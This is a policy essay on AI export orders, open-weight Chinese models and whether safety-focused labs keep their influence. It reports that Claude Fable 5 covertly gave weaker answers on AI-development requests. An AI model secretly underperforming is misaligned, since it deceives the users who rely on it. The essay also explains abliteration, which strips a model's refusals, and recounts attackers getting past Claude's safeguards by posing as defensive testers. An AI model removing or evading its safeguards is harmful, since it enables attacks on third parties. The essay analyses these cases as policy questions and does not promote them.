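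Before publishing the weights, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). That is close to what a safety-focused lab does, although Moonshot did the measuring itself and outsiders couldn't check its figures until the weights came out. AISI's result doesn't show whether the reduction worked, because its networks test a broader set of skills than exploit-writing, but it does show that a good deal of hacking ability remained.

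### What changes once the weights are public

Whoever downloads an open-weight model gets only the refusals that training built into it, without the provider's filters, and can remove those refusals too.

Abliteration is a cheap way to remove a model's refusals without retraining it. A programmer runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, compares its internal activity, and finds the pattern that appears when it refuses, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. One person can publish the edited copy for everyone else. CAISI therefore treats its results on GLM-5.2's safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

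Moonshot also can't fix the copies of K3 that people already have. If someone finds a dangerous use for the model, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it. By contrast, Anthropic's stricter classifier covered every Fable 5 user from the day the model returned.

Nobody outside sees how people use a private copy either. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski relay an estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and say that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the requests went through its service. If the group had run a model on its own machines, only the victims could have noticed. However, the attackers had first got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive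 testing.

Open weights also have safety benefits. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai for access, and researchers can study the inner workings of an open model in ways that closed providers rarely allow. AISI lists private hosting and some kinds of safety research among the benefits. A company or cloud provider that runs K3 can also add its own filters and keep its own logs, though nothing requires this. Even with this access, researchers have no reliable way to rule out a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently.

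Developers have no shared rule for when releasing weights is acceptable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, and proposes that developers use a risk assessment to decide how openly to release each model. Developers can also change the model itself before release, as the developer of K3.1 Pro did. This is harder for attackers to get around than a filter, which they can leave out.

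### The buyer's risk and the risk to everyone else

If a Dutch insurer moves its claims work from Claude to K3 on its own servers, its customers' data no longer goes to an American company, and no American order can stop the service. Its main new risks are that K3 makes a bad decision or obeys a malicious email. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises setting explicit limits. The insurer can reduce much of this risk by restricting what K3 may do without a person's approval.

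K3 will write exploits, but that hardly affects the insurer, whose staff don't ask for them. The insurer's programmers may even prefer a model that refuses less, after seeing Fable 5's filter divert harmless coding requests. So a sensible buyer can choose a model with weak protection against misuse, because most of the resulting harm falls on other people.

But the insurer's choice doesn't create much of that harm. A criminal can download K3 whether or not the insurer uses it. Moonshot caused the main increase in risk by publishing the weights, which it had planned to do before anyone knew how many foreign buyers would come. This significantly weakens the argument that erratic controls make AI less safe by sending buyers to open models.

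The remaining effects are indirect. A dishonest employee, or an intruder on the insurer's network, could use a powerful model that no outside provider monitors. More users would attract more engineers to make K3 cheaper and easier to run, which would help criminals too. And the insurer would stop paying a lab that spends some of that money on safety. These effects are probably small for any one buyer and matter only if a great many buyers move.

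### China's draft export controls

A buyer who leaves an American lab because Washington might cut off access needs to know whether anyone could cut off the replacement. Another American lab is subject to the same government. Mistral is outside American jurisdiction but, like almost everyone, depends on American chips. A buyer considering Chinese models has to consider what Beijing might do.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The effect on a foreign buyer would depend on how it uses a Chinese model.

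| How the buyer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |
| Weights of a listed model in a future open release | Simplified licence |
| A Chinese company installs a listed model on servers abroad | Licence |
| Website, app or programming interface | Not covered |

So a company that has already downloaded K3 can keep it, and the draft wouldn't interrupt service for a company that sends its requests to Moonshot. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, much the same reason Washington gave in June.

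The controls would still give the ministry a say over future open releases of listed technology, and officials could delay even a simplified licence. It may also be unclear what the exemption covers. K3.1 Pro was made by further training K3's base, and lawyers could disagree about whether such a successor counts as already public. Unsure Chinese companies might hold back releases that the ministry would have allowed, much as banks refuse permitted payments.

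Beijing has given foreign buyers more warning than Washington gave Anthropic's customers, since buyers can read the draft list before the final one takes effect. Until then, however, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Beijing can also act without a published rule, as it did in January when customs officials turned away Nvidia's H200 chips.

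Developers could also stop releasing open models for commercial reasons. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105m, according to CAISI, and Anthropic earned about 160 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Giving away weights attracts users but may not bring in income, so a developer under pressure from investors might keep its next model closed. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and interface before publishing the weights. Its next models may also take longer if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad.

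If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, stored copies would still work, but they would fall further behind the leading models every month. That might be fine for sorting insurance claims, though it would be a serious problem for a company that needs AI to find flaws in its software before attackers do.

### American limits on Chinese open models

The US government cannot switch off a copy of K3 in a Dutch data centre, but it can make the copy awkward to use. Bills in Congress differ widely in scope. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would ban all imports of Chinese AI technology. The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would mainly stop federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries.

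The safety argument for limits is that nobody can recall a model whose safeguards can be removed. But an American import ban would do little about that risk and would mostly affect law-abiding companies, because criminals abroad could keep using the weights and criminals in the United States would presumably ignore the ban. Supporters have stronger arguments about espionage and dependence on a rival. Open models also have organised support. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe two open letters from the summer of 2026, one on the importance of open-weight models and the other calling for controls on the pace of AI development.

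An American ban could still affect the Dutch insurer if it rents K3 from an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt, because the cloud company might have to remove the model. The insurer would then need another host. Switching would be easier than it was for Anthropic's customers in June, because the insurer could run the same weights elsewhere. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot's custom licence lets other companies run K3 on their own infrastructure. The move would still take time, and other customers might be looking for space with the same few hosts.

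A vague American measure could discourage buyers from doing things it doesn't forbid. Since January 2025 Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what companies may supply to it. The listing doesn't forbid anyone from using its published weights. But a bank's compliance officer who finds Z.ai on a government blacklist may not check what the listing covers, and an American client might ask its European suppliers to promise that they use no Chinese AI. Loan agreements spread caution about sanctions in a similar way. Woodward and Rogoyski have good reason to call the open-weight hedge "at once more capable and more politically exposed than is commonly assumed".

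### The cost of running a large model

Owning the weights protects a buyer only if it can get the chips to run them. K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so 20 chips would hold the model with almost no memory left for users' work. Servers usually have eight chips each, so a company would need three servers, or 24 chips. At about $27,000 per chip, the price implied by the Chinese orders in January, the chips alone would cost about $650,000. Storing the weights less precisely could roughly halve the number of chips needed, with some loss of quality.

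Small buyers will therefore use someone else's servers. CAISI itself ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips in the cloud, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of frontier computing power. A host in the buyer's own country would at least not have to obey a foreign order to stop service.

A company that wants K3 only as a backup could rent the chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 24 chips cost about $630,000 a year, close to the $0.6m assumed for a fallback in the earlier buyer model. Most of that money would go on idle machines, so many companies will prefer to store the weights and rent chips only when they lose their main supplier. That works well if only one company loses its supplier, but if Washington cut off a leading American model for every foreign customer at once, they would all be looking for chips on the same day.

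## What the restrictions did to the influence of safety-focused labs

A buyer who moves from Claude to Kimi K3 stops paying Anthropic, even if the move does little other harm. Many people who work on AI safety want a careful lab to lead the industry, and a lab that loses customers may lose the revenue it needs to lead.

Anthropic is the obvious test case because the June order named its models and the Future of Life Institute gives it the highest safety grade. That grade is only a C+, and OpenAI and Google are close behind. All three test for dangerous abilities, publish results and hold some products back, so all three are safety-focused labs to some degree. A customer who moves between them therefore barely changes the group's influence. Some critics would not call Anthropic safety-focused. *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that its leaders gave early staff and investors the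 impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it then released models that did. If the critics are right, Anthropic's influence was less useful for safety to begin with.

### Why a careful lab would want to lead

The theory of leverage includes four claims. A lab with many customers can pay for the researchers and computing power that keep its models ahead, and for safety work that earns nothing. Rivals may copy its safety practices once it has shown that they are affordable. Governments have reason to listen to a company whose models they need. A lab that is well ahead can slow down to study a dangerous model without anyone overtaking it.

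Room to slow down matters most to people who expect AI systems to take over AI research. Progress might then become very fast, and they want the leading lab to be willing to use its lead to proceed more cautiously. But a lab could have plenty of money and political access and still refuse to slow down, so claims about its money, its access and its willingness to slow down each need their own evidence.

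### Money and the technical lead

Money helps with safety work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. It also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a change that Anthropic says hurts it with customers. A poorer company would find both harder. But no lab publishes a figure showing how much of each extra dollar goes to safety, and most of the money clearly goes elsewhere. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

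The order did not leave Anthropic short of money. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October, before it went public. Its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, and it took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. OpenAI, which received no such order, took in about $10 billion that quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

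Anthropic also kept a narrow technical lead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). A Google model had held first place in late October. Leading labs now release new models every few weeks, which probably did more to narrow Anthropic's lead than the 18 days without Fable 5.

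### Practices that rivals copy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing itself to stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months. They appear to have copied Anthropic, although METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had helped develop the idea and promoted it, and the British government had asked developers for such policies.

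The most demanding part of Anthropic's original policy, an implied commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, did not spread. Anthropic itself dropped the commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, four months before the June order. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning that if it slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Anthropic thus used the theory of leverage to justify giving up a safety commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* now has a separate section on what the whole industry would need to do at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risks low.

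Since June, Anthropic's main attempt to set a common practice has been its scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little skill does it need?
- How easily could someone else find it?

On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that Amazon reported would score low on the first two criteria, since weaker models could find the same flaws and the technique was narrow. It might score higher on the third, because it consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. So the scale would have made the June order look like an overreaction, and officials could fairly suspect a company in a dispute of writing a scale that vindicates it.

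The scale will have more influence if companies with no stake in that dispute adopt it. Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners and invited others to join. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three sell Claude, so their support is weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Meta would accept the same rules.

### Room to slow down

Anthropic has used its lead this way at least once. In April it judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, gave it to selected organisations for defensive work, and waited until June to sell a version with strong safeguards. This gave defenders two months to fix their software, during which Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos but kept building new models.

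A real slowdown would be a much bigger sacrifice, and Anthropic has said it won't attempt one alone. On 4 June it published an essay saying the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that any slowdown would need worldwide coordination, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October prospectus, which also describes a business plan that depends on using AI to automate AI research and says Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic had the top-ranked model and $131 billion, and still didn't think it could slow down on its own. That is fairly strong evidence against this part of the theory, at least while rivals are only weeks behind.

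Some critics argue that commercial success makes a lab less careful. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that each loosening of Anthropic's scaling policy came at a higher valuation. This timing proves little, because the valuation rose so steadily that almost any policy change would have coincided with an increase. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The falling scores are better evidence that the commitments got weaker, but they don't show why.

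Competition could explain the change even if money didn't corrupt Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company gave up its promise to stop when continuing would be dangerous because it thought keeping the promise wouldn't make the world safer while rivals raced ahead. The critics might reply that a company with less to lose would have reached a different conclusion. An outsider could tell the two explanations apart only if rivals agreed to slow down and Anthropic still refused.

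Going public may add to the pressure. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of shares, which limits what outside investors can demand. But the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its public mission, and many employees presumably own shares that would lose value if the company slowed down. Not all employees put the value of their shares first. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned in September, warning that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives".

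### The argument that the order punished caution

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, a gloomy, tentative argument circulated among people who care about AI safety. It started from the hope that a careful lab would gain a real lead and use it to slow down as AI began to automate AI research. With Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic had pulled ahead by a surprising margin. Its caution had also caused it trouble, because its safeguards annoyed customers and its warnings about Mythos attracted officials' attention. The government then singled it out over a weakness that other labs' models shared.

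According to this argument, the order would slow Anthropic's research because it barred the company's foreign employees from its best models. A careful lab's lead might last only months, so even a few lost weeks could matter. Other American developers, unsure what might trigger an order against them, might slow down for reasons unrelated to safety, while Chinese labs carried on. Coming after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the order also looked like part of a pattern in which the government put companies at a disadvantage for making safety commitments.

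The claim about lost research can be roughly checked. One outside estimate was that Mythos made Anthropic's research 1.55 times as fast, and some employees informally guessed 4 times. If all its researchers lost the model for 18 days and older models gave them no help, they would have lost 18 × (1 − 1/1.55), or about 6 days of progress, by the first estimate and about two weeks by the second. The true loss was smaller because Opus 4.8 was still available. If the lead was three months, the order used up at most 7 to 15% of it.

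The same calculation for a six-month order gives a loss of nine to nineteen weeks, which could have eliminated the lead. So the argument was reasonable as a warning about a long ban, and it was written when nobody knew how long the ban would last.

### What the order cost in money

The commercial loss was probably small too. Fable 5 made up 11.4% of what Ramp's business customers spent with Anthropic in July. If that share held worldwide, the model would have earned about $21 million a day at the third quarter's rate, or $380 million over 18 days. That is about 2% of a quarter's revenue, and it overstates the loss because many customers used Opus 4.8 instead. The Next Web also reported that subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, a period covering more than half of the shutdown. Anthropic's published revenue rates can't isolate the effect of so short a suspension,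 as Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out.

Investors seem to have agreed that the damage was limited. The forecasting company FutureSearch modelled Anthropic's stock market listing during the order and again after the government lifted it. Its pessimistic valuation rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion, and its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion, with a listing in November. Anthropic listed on 19 November, raised a record $81.3 billion and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price might have been higher without the order, but the order didn't shut Anthropic out of the capital markets.

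### A precedent for government control

The order pleased some people who worry about AI. Until June, federal policy on the most capable models was mostly voluntary testing, and now the government had shown that it could take a leading model offline in an evening. The Center for AI Safety suggests that a government willing to block models for their hacking abilities could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. People who think the labs will never slow down on their own might value this power more than Anthropic's lead.

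But an export order is badly suited to that purpose, since it restricts who may receive a model and does little to limit what a company does with it internally. An order like the one in June would not have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face. After such incidents, the White House chose a voluntary agreement over another order. The precedent had some effect on OpenAI, which had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but so far officials have used that precedent for cyber risks and not for the larger ones.

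### Whether Anthropic brought it on itself

Several commentators blamed Anthropic's warnings. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, thinks the company exaggerated the danger, possibly for publicity, and that this helped produce a pointless ban. *Fable's Iron Curtain* considers Anthropic sincere and says the administration took its warnings literally, perhaps partly out of spite. It adds that Anthropic could have withdrawn the model temporarily when officials first called. The Center for AI Safety is more sympathetic to the government and thinks Anthropic's own judgement of Mythos 5 gave officials a foreseeable reason to step in if the safeguards were weak.

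Lewis thinks the danger was small and that both the warnings and the order were mistakes, while the Center for AI Safety thinks the danger may have justified intervening. Yet both accounts imply that a company would have been less likely to get a letter if it had kept quiet. Britain's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 (71%) about level with Mythos (69%) on expert hacking tasks, and OpenAI got no letter for that model. So blaming Anthropic's warnings doesn't answer the argument that the order punished disclosure, and if anything supports it.

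### The limits that users couldn't see

Anthropic had restricted Fable 5 in a questionable way before the government did. It disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Users saw a notice when the model diverted a request about hacking or biology, but they would get no notice when it weakened an answer about AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

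The small share did little to reassure AI researchers, because nobody who got a poor answer could tell whether it was one of the 300. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated.

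Howard's objection is the most damaging to the theory of leverage. If a careful lab should stay ahead, it has a safety reason to hinder its rivals, and that reason is impossible to distinguish from an ordinary commercial one. Anthropic apologised within about a day, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and made the limits visible but kept them in place.

The Stimson Center extends the criticism to Anthropic's restrictions in general. It accepts that a limited release may have been right for Mythos but warns that less friendly companies could use the same approach to control who gets AI and what answers they receive. It also thinks restrictions divert money and attention from fixing vulnerable software, which would protect people no matter which model an attacker used.

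### Do labs now disclose less?

A lab's managers could have concluded from the events of June that their own safety disclosures can be used against them. Critics learned about the hidden limits from Anthropic's own system card, and officials could quote Anthropic's statements about Mythos. GovAI describes an older version of this problem. Under Anthropic's previous scaling policy, announcing that a model had reached a higher level of danger could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to announce it. The threat of an export order adds another reason.

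Despite this, the labs have kept publishing a good deal. Anthropic described the Amazon finding in some detail, started a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and later published a further post on Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a standard for them. The admission therefore exposed OpenAI to the charge of breaking its own rules, which it could have avoided by saying less.

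Stock market rules also push companies towards disclosure, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. However, Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus mentions these risks only briefly and plays them down to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Outsiders also learn much less from a sentence in a prospectus than from a technical report.

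There is some evidence of concealment, but it is hard to link to the order. In September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models hacked outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives also ignored warnings before June, and the *Times* report shows only that the public learned of these warnings from journalists.

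The clearer change is that the government is due to get some safety information first. Anthropic's promises to the government in June included quick notice of significant jailbreaks and advance copies of its misuse reports. Meanwhile, the government may be telling the public less. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after the 2 June executive order. CAISI still published two in July, both of Chinese models.

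A researcher could test for a fall in disclosure by counting, in each lab's system cards from before and after June, the weaknesses that outside testers found and the lab reported. If testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute began to publish weaknesses that the labs had left out, that would also suggest the labs were disclosing less.

### Bargaining with Washington

Market position has given Anthropic some bargaining power with the government, but not much. The Pentagon valued Claude enough to threaten to force Anthropic to supply it, but banned it anyway. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic did better with the Commerce Department, which lifted its order in return for concessions. Bove called the result a "fragile truce".

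Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded in June that the government, not companies, would now decide which models and uses are too dangerous. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he also notes that companies can't be certain what form an intervention might take. His conclusion was fair in June, but by September the White House had handed much of the responsibility back to companies.

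On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outsiders and supervision by independent directors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu summarises its message as "police yourselves". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed in early December.

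| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December | A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December | A contract with an outside auditor |
| End of December | A public timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January | Minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January | If possible, a first compliance review by independent directors |

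The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies choose and presumably pay their own auditors. By comparison, when HSBC settled its sanctions case in 2012, it made promises to prosecutors who could have reopened the case if it broke them.

Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Anthropic had wanted a law on blocking unsafe models, and the accord refers only vaguely to future laws. David Sacks treated the accord as a success in itself, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's commercial strength therefore got it a part in the accord but not the policy it wanted.

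The accord may still do more to spread careful practices than Anthropic's example did. Anthropic already has safety teams and outside testers, so it probably has the least to change. An auditor with real access would be a considerable improvement for Meta and xAI, which scored a D+ and an F on the Future of Life Institute's index. But Basu presents the accord as a response to a run of alarming safety failures, some of them Anthropic's own, so the accord isn't good evidence that other companies were following Anthropic's lead.

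On the evidence so far, Anthropic kept its commercial and technical position after June. It had little room to slow down before the order and still has little. Control over the release of the most capable models shifted partly to the government, which now sees them earlier and has shown that it can stop them. Whether that makes AI safer depends on how well officials use this power, which they have so far used once by surprise and once by private request. The shift is also limited, because neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department had any say in the release of K3.1 Pro.
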